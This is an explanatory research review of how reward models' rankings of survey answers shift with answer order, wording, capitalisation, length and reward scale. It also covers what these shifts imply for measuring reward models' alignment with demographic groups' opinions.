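Opinion questions could be more sensitive to answer order than knowledge questions because no answer is correct and several may have similar rewards. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that position bias is strongest when the candidate answers are close in quality. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) similarly found that in decision models, which choose from a list of options in a single step, order mostly affected the choice among the few options that a model already ranked highest. Order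 also changed the answer more often when the model was uncertain. If the same is true of reward models, order would mainly affect the ranking of answers whose rewards are close, such as "probably happen" and "probably not happen."

### Models that compare answers

Position bias can be severe in models that read two answers together. Many of these are generative reward models or judges, which are language models that write out a verdict. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) swapped the order of the two responses in tests of instruction following. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) did the same with correct and incorrect mathematical proofs. The table gives some of their results.

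| Model | Task | Score in one order | Score in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | Following instructions (PPE-IFEval) | 75.8% | 29.6% |
| RM-R1-7B | Following instructions (InfoBench) | 81.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Judging proofs | 85.0% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Judging proofs | 94.9% | 9.8% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the first proof almost regardless of its content, so its accuracy looks excellent when the correct proof comes first. Random guessing would pick the correct proof 50% of the time in either order.

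Other studies counted how often swapping the two answers reversed the verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four language models each judged 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, and the swap reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. *AesRM* (2026) tested UniRM, a reward model that compares videos, and found that the swap reversed its verdict on 29.9% of pairs in one test and 10.4% in another.

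Order affects some models much less. Rubric-ARM, introduced in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, gave similar results in every order, perhaps because its developers randomised the order during training. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) examined 15,000 rankings by language models, each of five responses. The response in each position ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position made no difference.

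However, an even average can hide individual reversals. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first on half the questions and whichever comes second on the rest, each position wins half the time even though every verdict depends on order. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), training moved a generative reward model's average preference for the first answer towards 50%, but the preference kept varying between batches of training data until the developers added a specific correction. Only swapping the answers on each question shows whether a particular verdict is stable, so anyone who surveys a pairwise or generative reward model would need to do this before treating its choice as an opinion.

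### Testing all 24 orders

A proper test of Elle's job question would score all four options under all 24 orders. Suppose a pointwise reward model has underlying rewards of 0.2 for "definitely happen", 1.0 for "probably happen", 0.8 for "probably not happen" and −0.5 for "definitely not happen". It also adds 0.3 to whichever option is listed first. Each option comes first in six orders, which gives these invented results.

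| First on the list | Orders | Definitely | Probably | Probably not | Definitely not | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely | 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | Probably |
| Probably | 6 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | Probably |
| Probably not | 6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.5 | Probably not |
| Definitely not | 6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | Probably |
| Average | 24 | 0.275 | 1.075 | 0.875 | −0.425 | Probably |

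"Probably happen" ranks first in 18 of the 24 orders and "probably not happen" in the other six, so the top answer differs from the usual one in 25% of orders. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) also uses the pairwise flip rate, the share of pairs of orders that give different answers. Here it is 39%, or 108 of 276 pairs.

Comparing only the original and reversed lists would miss the effect, because "probably happen" ranks first in both. Testing the original and five random orders would miss it about 18% of the time. The reversed list is still worth examining separately for a scale like this one, since pollsters reverse scales but don't shuffle them. A change that appears only in scrambled lists matters less for such a scale than for a question whose options have no natural order.

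Averaging the rewards over all 24 orders gives each option the same bonus of 0.075, so the gap between the top two answers returns to 0.2. Each prompt's arbitrary constant also cancels out of the gaps. After the softmax, "probably happen" has a share of 40%, compared with 36% to 48% in individual orders. A researcher should report the flip rate alongside the average, because a model with no order effect would have the same averaged distribution.

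The full test needs 96 scores for an item with four options and 600 for one with five. Liu and colleagues use a smaller design, a Latin square, in which each option appears exactly once in each position. With four options, this takes four orders and 16 scores. It would detect the effect in the example, where one of the four orders would put "probably not happen" on top. It can underestimate other effects, because an untested order might change the answer.

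Testing every order becomes impractical for long lists, where order may also matter more. When Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's decision model on sorting requests into categories, its accuracy in the worst of the tested orders was 2.2% below its average with four options and 55.8% below it with 151. Survey questions rarely have more than a handful of options, so testing every order is more practical for them. Elle checked one question, citing limited computing power and time. If all 493 OpinionQA items had four options, testing every order would take about 47,000 scores per model. That is roughly half as many as Elle's test on BBQ, a set of 31,372 questions about stereotypes with three answers each.

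## Does rewording the question or the answers change a reward model's ranking?

Rewording changes a reward model's ranking so often that one version of a survey item can't establish the model's opinion. In one test for stereotypes, adding one line of instruction changed 13–23% of decisions. In a test of paraphrased questions, the most accurate model ranked four answers the same way under all three phrasings only 58% of the time. Averages over many items usually changed less. Almost all of this evidence comes from ethics, stereotypes and everyday chat requests, so it doesn't show how often rewording would change a ranking of survey opinions.

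### "Best", "greatest" and "worst"

Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score every token as "the greatest thing ever", then repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". "Best" and "greatest" mean nearly the same here, and each of the ten models gave highly correlated scores under those two wordings. This is reassuring, but scores can correlate highly over more than 100,000 tokens even if the order of the top few changes, and a survey item has only a handful of options.

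Changing "best" to "worst" in the question did not simply reverse the scores. As one would expect, some tokens scored high under only one wording, and many scored low under both, since a fragment of computer code is a bad answer to either question. But a few tokens scored high under both, including "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own) and noncommittal replies such as "depends" and "impossible". A reward model that scores "depends" highly regardless of the question might also score "neither" highly on a survey item without having a moderate opinion.

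People also answer opposite questions inconsistently, since more of them would "not allow" a speech than would "forbid" it. The comparison is loose, because thousands of answers can be neither "best" nor "worst", while there is little middle ground between "forbid" and "allow". A closer copy of the survey experiment would score "yes" and "no" as answers to both the "forbid" and "allow" questions and check whether the higher-scoring answer switches.

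The question's wording also affected which words the models distinguished most finely. Under "best", the scores of nine models rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. Under "worst", five models showed the opposite pattern. If the same happens with survey scales, asking how good something is could produce a larger gap between "very good" and "somewhat good" than between "somewhat bad" and "very bad". This would change the opinion distribution without changing the ranking.

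### Adding an instruction

A reward model may rank answers strangely because the template doesn't make the task clear. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found an example in an ethics test. In one template, they asked whether "the following action" was morally acceptable, and the two responses described an acceptable action and an unacceptable one. Neither description answers a yes-or-no question, so it's unclear which should score higher. In a second template, they asked for a description of a morally acceptable action.

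They made similar changes to the templates for two bias tests. For StereoSet, the set of stereotyped and other continuations that Elle also used, they added an instruction to continue the text. For WinoGender, which compares pronouns in sentences such as "The technician told the customer that she could pay with cash", they added an instruction to complete the sentence.

The table shows results for five reward models. Each cell gives the percentage with the original template, then with the new one. The bias results were converted to percentages from the published log-odds.

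| Reward model | Acceptable action scored higher | Continuation that contradicts the stereotype scored higher | "She" scored above "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 56.8 → 97.6 | 49 → 49 | 27 → 39 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 54.0 → 95.9 | 46 → 51 | 51 → 41 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 39.4 → 99.6 | 47 → 47 | 47 → 53 |
| InternLM2-7B | 89.3 → 97.3 | 59 → 45 | 60 → 64 |
| Eurus-7B | 67.5 → 97.4 | 45 → 47 | 65 → 70 |

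With the original template, INF-ORM-70B scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on the ethics test, which could have suggested that it favoured immoral actions. With the new template, it scored highest of the five models. Scores on a second ethics test, which asks which of two situations is more pleasant, rose from 42–59% to 69–79%. On long Reddit posts, all five models stayed close to guessing even with the new template's clearer instruction.

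These results matter for Elle's measurements because Elle's template also looks unlike the conversations that reward models are trained on, and it has no instruction to choose one of the listed options. Adding that instruction might not change the ranking, or it might change it as much as the new template did in the ethics test.

Adding the instruction changed 13% to 23% of each model's 2,123 decisions on StereoSet. For Skywork-8B and INF-ORM-70B, these changes almost completely cancelled out in the overall percentage, but InternLM2-7B went from seeming to avoid stereotypes to seeming to favour them slightly. Without the instruction, InternLM2-7B had also scored an irrelevant sentence above the stereotype 56% of the time, unlike the other four models. With the instruction, this fell to 13%, and the model looked much like the rest.

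The results by type of stereotype were steadier. With the original template, all five models tended to favour stereotypes about gender, four favoured stereotypes about professions, and most tended to avoid stereotypes about race. Ghazaryan and Dönmez report that the scores for all three kept their direction wherever they differed from zero. This is good evidence for the larger effects, but InternLM2-7B's original scores for gender and profession were too close to zero to have a clear direction, so no change in them could count as a reversal.

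WinoGender was the most sensitive test. The new instruction changed 9–32% of decisions and greatly weakened Skywork-8B's preference for "he" over "she". All five models now scored "they" above both "he" and "she", although two had previously scored "he" above "they".

Small changes to the start of a user's request can also systematically shift a reward model's preferences. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues called this prefix bias and found such shifts along racial and gender lines. Similarly, a language model can change its answer when the prompt introduces the user as a Republican.

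### The noise floor

Some decisions change even when the text stays the same. Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored identical inputs with a different batch size, the number of texts the computer processes together. This reversed between 0.2% and 4.3% of decisions on StereoSet and between 2% and 20% on WinoGender. Batch size can change the order of the calculations and therefore the rounding errors.

A tiny rounding error can reverse the ranking of two WinoGender sentences, because they differ by one pronoun and often have almost equal rewards. For ArmoRM-8B, the average gap between "she" and "he" was only about 0.002 for each occupation. Such errors hardly affect the correlation of 0.9996 or higher that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found between rewards when the same models run on different hardware, because that correlation covers responses of very different quality.

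On StereoSet, even the smallest effect of the new template, 13%, is three times the largest effect of batch size alone. On WinoGender the two ranges overlap, so a model that changed 15% of its decisions when given the instruction might have changed nearly as many without it. But the rounding errors behind the batch-size effect should push decisions in both directions, so they can't easily explain a large shift in the total, such as Skywork-8B's rise from 27% to 39%.

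Retraining a reward model changes more decisions than rescoring it. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained a small reward model with the same settings, the new version ordered 15–19% of response pairs differently. The new template changed about the same share on StereoSet, although the two studies used different pairs. A small lean on a few items might therefore come from one training run rather than from the data or the method, even if it holds across many wordings.

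### Rewording only the question

The best evidence on paraphrased questions comes from *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), whose dataset contains 1,097 tasks. Language models wrote four responses to each task, varying the style, for example how formal, detailed or technical they were. For each response, the models then wrote a question that it suited better than the other three did. When the task was to define armed robbery, the models wrote a question from someone preparing legal documents for a terse, formal definition, and one from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers for a chatty explanation.

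Each question had three phrasings with the same meaning. For example, a person preparing legal documents asked for a "precise, objective definition" in one version and an "exact, neutral" one in another. The four responses stayed the same, so only the question's wording could change their ranking.

The most accurate of the 24 models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked the four responses in the same order under all three phrasings in 57.95% of cases. No model exceeded 60.4%. Three random rankings would all match only 0.17% of the time, so the models' rankings are far from arbitrary. The test is also strict, because swapping only the third and fourth responses counts as a failure. Still, in about two cases in five, a researcher who chose another phrasing could have reported a different ranking.

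Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. Zhou and Li used a language model to write them and kept those with a similarity of at least 0.70 to the original. Another model computed the similarity by representing the meaning of each text as numbers. They checked a random 20% of the dataset by hand. A small change of emphasis could justify a different ranking when the responses differ mainly in style.

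Consistent rankings don't show that a reward model has understood the question, because a model that ignored the question would give the same ranking under every phrasing. Two models trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model, came close to the most consistent models, with 55.9% and 58.8%. But when Zhou and Li compared two responses at a time, these two models scored the more suitable one higher only about 55% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. An opinion test therefore needs some questions that should change the ranking, as well as paraphrases.

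RMGAP also tested language models that read all four responses and wrote out a ranking. The most accurate one, with 235 billion parameters, did about as well as the best single-score reward model but gave consistent rankings only 16.34% of the time. Zhou and Li attribute this to the difficulty of ranking four responses at once. However, they shuffled the responses before each ranking to reduce position bias, so some of the inconsistency may come from response order rather than wording.

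In their *Poolwise* tests, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski include three paraphrases of each prompt written by the language model Qwen3-8B. They measure both the absolute shift and the average signed shift in scores. This suits their purpose of comparing responses across prompts, but an opinion depends on the gaps between rewards. If a paraphrase lowers the reward for "yes" from 2.0 to 1.2 and raises the reward for "no" from 0.5 to 1.3, the average signed shift is zero, but "no" now ranks first.

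### Rewording the question and answers together

Reward models can become much less accurate when the answers change as well. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of change to texts from RewardBench, a standard benchmark that tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher. For the paraphrase test, a language model rewrote the prompt and both responses without changing their meaning. Other tests added typos, deleted words or changed the formatting.

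The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, for five single-score reward models. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

| Reward model | Paraphrase | Typos from neighbouring keys | One word deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 10 | −6 | −1 |
| InternLM2-20B | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 15 | 17 | 4 |

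If accuracy falls by 16 points, at least 16% of the pairs changed order. The true share is higher if the paraphrase also corrected some of the model's mistakes, because each correction offsets a new mistake in the accuracy figure. Accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for counting how often the ranking changes.

Tjuatja and colleagues found that typos affect language models, and these results suggest that they affect some reward models too. Paraphrasing had a larger effect than typos on most of the models in the table, even though the typos altered about 30% of words and made the text look much stranger.

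Paraphrasing also changes more than a text's choice of words. One of Wu and colleagues' examples asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The worse response says that "common ocean animals include" sharks, whales and dolphins. Its paraphrase gives the same facts but is wordier, saying that the ocean is home to "a variety of creatures", including the same three. Wu and colleagues checked some paraphrases by hand and found them reasonable, but couldn't guarantee that every paraphrase kept the original meaning. Since they rewrote both the questions and the responses, we can't tell from their results which mattered more.

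The single-score model with the highest accuracy on the original texts was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 changes. A ranking of reward models by their opinions could be just as sensitive to the wording of its items.

### When the reward follows the phrase

The survey options "a very good thing" and "a somewhat good thing" express different degrees of approval, but "very" is also a more common word than "somewhat". If a reward model favours common words, it could score "a very good thing" higher for a reason unrelated to its meaning.

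Christian and colleagues tested for this by comparing each word's reward with how often the word appears in English. Because positive words also tend to be common, they repeated the analysis controlling for each word's sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher rewards to more common words.

| Prompt | Without allowing for sentiment | Allowing for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
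| "Best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "Greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "Worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

Controlling for sentiment removes much of the apparent preference for common words when the question asks for the "best" thing, but the preference remains when it asks for the "worst". Christian and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from the language models that reward models are built on, since those models learn to predict common words. Obscure words may also often be worse one-word answers, which would make part of the preference reasonable.

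Capitalization alone can change a ranking. In Christian and colleagues' results for "greatest", a model with three billion parameters gave "love" a reward of 2.28 and "opportunity" 2.41. Capitalizing the first letters reversed the order, with "Love" at 2.67 and "Opportunity" at 2.64. "LOVE" got 3.25. Taken literally, the gap between "love" and "LOVE" means a judge would prefer "LOVE" 72% of the time, although both answers express the same opinion.

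The names of social groups are a more serious example. Christian and colleagues searched for the short replies that a small reward model scored lowest, and the word "Jews" was among the results for both the "greatest" thing ever and the "worst". If the low score under "greatest" reflected hostility, the word should have scored high under "worst". The model seems to give the word itself a low score, perhaps because groups that face abuse appear so often in the rejected responses used for training. This is still harmful, since a policy might learn to avoid mentioning these groups at all. A survey option could also score low because it names a group, whatever it says about the group.

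Length is another possible cause. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's test of which situation is more pleasant, all five models tended to favour the longer description. Each extra token raised a description's odds of being preferred by about 7–15%, so ten extra tokens would multiply them by roughly two to four. This hardly affected accuracy, because the pleasant and unpleasant descriptions were about equally long on average. Length did not explain the StereoSet results either. The irrelevant sentences were shorter than the stereotypes, but when Ghazaryan and Dönmez replaced them with irrelevant sentences of matching length, every model's preference kept the same direction.

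A preference for longer text therefore biases results most when one view consistently takes more words to express, which can easily happen with survey scales. In Elle's item about the changing US population, "Neither a good nor bad thing" has six words and "A very good thing" has four. A reward model that favours longer answers would slightly raise the neutral option's score on every item that uses this scale.

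Grammar can have the same effect. Replacing "she" with "they" sometimes requires replacing "was" with "were". Skywork-8B scored the version with "they" higher in 76% of the pairs where the verb changed and in 54% of the others. ArmoRM-8B and INF-ORM-70B showed differences of about the same size. The test was designed to measure attitudes to gender-neutral language, but it was partly measuring a preference between verb forms.

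Dialect could matter too, especially for free-text replies. Mire and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models often score text in African American English below equivalent text in mainstream American English. Multiple-choice options mostly avoid this problem because the pollster writes them all in the same dialect, but it may affect a dataset like PRISM, whose prompts come from people who write in many ways.

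Wu and colleagues found that such cues can far outweigh the content. They added the comment "# bad" after each line of correct computer code and "# good" after each line of incorrect code. The comments don't affect what the code does, but Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 93% to 22%. When both versions had the comment "# bad", its accuracy stayed at 93%, so it is useful to keep any irrelevant wording the same across survey answers.

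### Separating the view from its wording

For a yes–no question, a researcher can separate the view from the word by asking the question both ways. Suppose one version asks whether the government should raise taxes on high incomes, and the other asks whether it should leave them as they are. "Yes" supports higher taxes in the first version and opposes them in the second. If a reward model has a view on taxes and also a general preference for "yes", and the two simply add together, then

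gap in the first version = view + preference for "yes"

gap in the second version = −view + preference for "yes"

Each gap is the reward for "yes" minus the reward for "no". Half the difference between the gaps gives the view, and half their sum gives the preference for "yes". In the earlier example, "yes" scores 1.5 above "no" in the first version. If it scores 0.9 above "no" in the second, the view is (1.5 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.3, and the preference for "yes" is (1.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.2. The predicted chance that a judge would choose higher taxes is 82% based on the original gap, but 57% based on the view alone.

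The calculation also removes any advantage "yes" gets from being a common word. But it assumes that the two questions are exact opposites, and the experiments with "forbid" and "allow" show that such questions are hard to write. Someone who wants taxes cut would answer "no" to both versions.

Questions with longer answers need several wordings of each option. These should come in matched pairs, so that each phrasing is used for both sides. The table gives invented rewards for four phrasings of the answers to the question about raising taxes.

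| Form of the answer | In favour | Against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" / "No" | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| "Yes, it should" / "No, it should not" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| "It should raise them" / "It should not raise them" | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| "They are too low" / "They are high enough" | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 2.125 | 1.875 | 0.25 |

Here, an answer's wording affects its reward more than the view it expresses. The rewards for answers in favour range from 1.2 to 2.9, while the average gap between answers for and against is only 0.25. Comparing answers with mismatched wording can therefore mislead. Comparing "It should raise them" with "No" would give a gap of 1.3 and suggest that the model was 79% in favour, while comparing "Yes" with "It should not raise them" would give a gap of −1.1 and suggest that it was 25% in favour.

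Matching the forms removes most of this problem, but four pairs aren't enough to establish a lean. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from about −0.47 to 0.97, so the model could favour either side. With 16 pairs and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.49, which only just excludes zero. These intervals treat the wordings as a random sample of all possible ones, but a single author's wordings tend to resemble each other.

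Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested removing the question, by replacing each prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." Responses to the same original prompt still tended to receive similar scores, so part of a reward must come from the response alone. But the original prompts mattered too. Replacing them lowered the correlations between the average scores for each prompt and people's average ratings from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

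A researcher could apply the same control to a survey item by scoring its options after "Please respond." If the options keep the same ranking and similar gaps, the scores probably reflect how the options sound rather than their meaning as answers to the question. This result would need some caution because an answer about taxes is an odd reply to "Please respond", and a reward model may behave unusually with odd text. Full sentences are also harder to test this way than "yes" and "no" because "It should raise taxes on high incomes" expresses a view even without a question.

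Rewording the options makes the comparison with people less direct, because Pew's respondents saw the original wording and might have answered differently with another. The main comparison should therefore use the original options, and the new wordings should be used to test how much the model's result depends on phrasing. If the model's top answer changes under most of the new wordings, its alignment with any group on that item is not very informative.

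### Training reward models to ignore wording

Developers can train a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Wu and colleagues did this with a dataset in which people had rated single responses. A language model paraphrased each response, and the training penalty became

(reward − human rating)² + α × (reward − reward for the paraphrase)²

The first part rewards accuracy and the second penalises any difference between the original response and its paraphrase. The weight α was 10 in the main experiments. Each cell in the table gives the result for the ordinary model, trained only on the first part, and then for the new model, trained on both.

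| RewardBench category | Accuracy on original texts (%) | Average accuracy after the changes (%) | Fall caused by paraphrasing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

The training made a large difference on paraphrases in ordinary chat and safety, but almost none in difficult chat, where the two responses differ subtly. Survey options may be more like the difficult cases, since "probably happen" and "definitely happen" differ by one word. The new model was less accurate on the original texts in every category. Some of that loss may be harmless, if the ordinary model had been relying on superficial features of the benchmark. In safety, though, the new model was less accurate on the changed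 texts too.

Wu and colleagues trained the model only on paraphrases, but it also became less sensitive overall to typos, formatting and distracting text. When they used it to choose the best of many responses, another language model rated its choices above the ordinary model's in up to 59% of comparisons.

The method mainly addresses the wording of answers. Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the prompts during training, but this worked less well in early experiments, so they left the prompts unchanged. The new model may therefore still rank answers differently when the question is reworded, and the combined paraphrase test can't show whether it does.

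Removing one bias can also create another problem. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests, OffsetBias-8B, a reward model trained on data designed to reduce bias, showed almost no preference between "he" and "she" and avoided stereotypes about race and religion more strongly than any other highly ranked model. But it scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant, stereotypical one in 69% of pairs. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models still favoured longer responses after developers had balanced the training data.

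For opinion questions, developers also have to decide which wordings mean the same thing. A language model asked for a paraphrase might replace "welfare" with "assistance to the poor". Training a reward model to score answers about the two identically would make it look more consistent but remove a distinction that many people make.

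## Could reward models seem to agree with the same groups without sharing an opinion?

Two reward models can prefer opposite answers and still match the same demographic group best if each gives all the answers nearly equal rewards. Nearly equal rewards produce a nearly flat opinion distribution, which resembles whichever group is most evenly divided. Six of the seven reward models that Elle tested rank groups in nearly the same order, possibly because of how the groups answered rather than what the models prefer. The models could also agree because some of them share a developer, training data or base model, but Elle did not test either explanation.

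### The scale of the rewards

The softmax depends on the order of the rewards and the size of the gaps between them. Rewards of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 give four options shares of 33%, 27%, 22% and 18%. Multiplying every reward by ten keeps the same ranking but raises the first option's share to 86% and lowers the last option's to 0.2%.

The score gaps of real reward models differ in size by much more than a factor of ten. Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured the gap between five models' scores for "she" and "he" in sentences about 60 occupations. The table gives each model's average gap across occupations, regardless of which pronoun scored higher, and the share that a softmax would give the higher-scoring pronoun at that gap.

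| Reward model | Average gap | Share of the higher-scoring pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 26.975 | Almost exactly 100% |
| Skywork-8B | 1.253 | 78% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 0.293 | 57% |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.072 | 52% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.002 | 50.05% |

Taken literally, Eurus-7B's reward gaps mean it prefers one pronoun at odds of more than 500 billion to one, while ArmoRM-8B hardly distinguishes them. But some of Eurus-7B's large gaps favor one pronoun and some the other. Their signed average is −1.175 (95% confidence interval −10.63 to 7.88), so the model has no clear lean across occupations. Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute the difference in gap size to the models' different reward scales. To compare models, they count how often one answer outscores the other, since multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change that count.

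Reward models have no common scale to which their scores could be converted. *RewardBench* (2024) plotted the scores of 42 models and found that the scores usually don't follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which would suit reinforcement learning. Models trained by direct preference optimisation gave large negative scores, because their scores add up log probabilities over a whole response.

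### When the scale is meaningful

One argument for the softmax is that Bradley–Terry training fixes the scale of the rewards. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out, but multiplying the rewards does. Suppose 82% of labellers prefer "yes" to "no". The average training penalty is 0.47 when the reward for "yes" is 1.5 higher than the reward for "no". It rises to 0.65 if that gap is a tenth as large and to 2.70 if it is ten times as large. The penalty is lowest when the gap matches how often people agree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, likewise interprets larger gaps as more reliable preferences.

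This reply is correct for a calibrated model, whose predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. Across many pairs where such a model gives the higher-scoring response an 82% chance of being chosen, people choose it about 82% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking calibration on new comparisons instead of treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

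The reply fails if the developers used a different training method. ArmoRM-8B, for example, predicts ratings on 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and combines them into one score, so a gap of 1.5 need not mean 82%. The reply can also fail under ordinary Bradley–Terry training if each pair has only one label. A network large enough to memorise the labels can keep lowering its penalty by widening the gaps, even where a second labeller would have disagreed. Finally, a model calibrated on requests for recipes and computer code may not be calibrated on questions about immigration.

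Survey items add another difficulty because they often have more than two options. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on sets of four responses, converting the rewards into probabilities with the same softmax that Elle uses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but not always. Each set had a correct answer, so a 70% share meant a 70% chance of being correct, whereas in an opinion distribution it has to mean that 70% of people would choose that answer.

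A reward model can be perfectly calibrated on pairs of answers and still give the wrong survey shares. Thies and colleagues prove this with an example that can be restated as an invented population of 12 people. Four rank "good" first, "neither" second and "bad" third. Another four rank them in reverse, and one person holds each of the four remaining orders. Every pair of answers then splits the population six to six, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their comparisons gives all three answers the same reward and a predicted share of one third. In a survey, five people would choose "good", five "bad" and only two "neither", so the model makes a polarised population look evenly spread even though it predicts the split on every pair correctly.

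### Opposite preferences, same group

The following example is invented. An item has four ordered options, and two groups answer it as follows.

| Group | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| B | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Group A is almost evenly divided, while group B clearly favours option 4. One reward model gives the four options rewards of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, so it prefers option 1. A second model gives the same rewards in reverse order, so it prefers option 4. The table shows each model's alignment with each group, calculated with Elle's formula for ordered answers.

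| Rewards | Alignment with A | Alignment with B |
|---|---|---|
| First model (prefers option 1) | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Second model (prefers option 4) | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| All rewards equal | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| First model, rewards × 10 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Second model, rewards × 10 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

Both models match group A most closely, although the second model's top answer is also group B's. A model with no preference would match group A better than either of them does. Anyone who saw only the ranking of the groups would conclude that the two models agree.

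Multiplying the rewards by ten reveals the disagreement, because the first model still matches group A better but the second now matches group B better. Doubling the second model's rewards is enough to switch its ranking, giving an alignment of 0.81 with A and 0.91 with B. The answer the second model rewards most stays the same throughout, so which group it appears to match depends on a multiplier that may have no meaning.

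The multiplier also affects absolute alignment. Increasing the first model's rewards lowers its alignment with group A from 0.95 to 0.59. This could look like a large difference in opinion between two models, even though they rank all four answers identically. PairRM's scores could have been stretched by about this much, depending on how Elle combined its comparisons.

Averaging over hundreds of items doesn't remove this problem, although it might reveal a real opinion that a single item wouldn't. If a model's small preferences have nothing to do with the content of the questions, they tend to cancel out over many items, while the advantage of an evenly divided group remains.

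### Does this explain Elle's rankings?

They might. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that language models tend to match the groups whose answers are spread most evenly across the options, and some of those groups also ranked high with Elle's reward models. People on low incomes, for example, ranked high and gave the most even answers of any income group on Pew's surveys. Moderates gave the most even answers of any ideological group, while people with more extreme views ranked low.

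The match is suggestive, but Elle used only about a third of the Pew questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues analysed. A group could be evenly divided on the larger set and less so on the smaller one. It is also unclear how evenly divided Southerners and people with less education are, and Elle's main conclusion is about these groups.

Flat scores can't be the whole explanation either. Absolute alignment varied widely across the seven models, but it would have been nearly the same if all of them had nearly flat opinion distributions. Some of the models probably put most of the weight on one answer.

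A model with such lopsided shares can still favour certain groups without having an opinion. Imagine one that puts its whole share on a randomly chosen option of a four-point scale. Its average distance from a group, in steps, is

1 + half the share of the group that chose either end of the scale

This is because an end option is 1.5 steps from a random choice on average, while a middle option is 1 step away. The random model therefore aligns more with people who avoid the ends of the scale. In the example above, 45% of group A and 55% of group B chose an end option, which gives alignments of 0.592 and 0.575. This difference is tiny, but it is enough to affect a ranking if it is consistent, because a ranking ignores the size of differences. If people with strong political views choose "very good" and "very bad" more often than others, they would rank low for this reason alone.

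*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared the answers of ten language models with those of individual people in European survey data. Overall alignment ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, yet the models were similar in which groups they matched better or worse than average. This pattern closely resembles Elle's results, but it fits either explanation. The language models might share opinions, or some groups might be easier to match regardless of a model's preferences.

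### The test that would decide it

Elle's existing rewards are enough to test the hypothesis. The first step is to replace every reward with zero, use Elle's formula to calculate the alignment of these flat scores with each of the 60 groups, and rank the groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead compared alignment with entropy, a measure of how evenly a group's answers are spread. Entropy ignores the order of the options, which Elle's formula takes into account. For example, a group split equally between options 1 and 2 has the same entropy as one split equally between options 2 and 3, but flat scores have an alignment of 0.67 with the first group and 0.83 with the second.

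The second step is to shuffle each model's rewards among the options of each item, rank the groups again, and repeat this many times. Shuffling keeps the gaps between rewards the same size but breaks the connection between an answer and its reward. If the shuffled scores rank the groups as the real ones do, the content of the answers isn't producing the ranking. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) uses a related check on language models that imitate survey respondents, comparing them with a baseline made by randomly shuffling people's real answers.

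Both baselines are necessary because flat scores show how much groups with evenly spread answers benefit, while shuffled scores show what advantage remains when a model's scores are confident but arbitrary.

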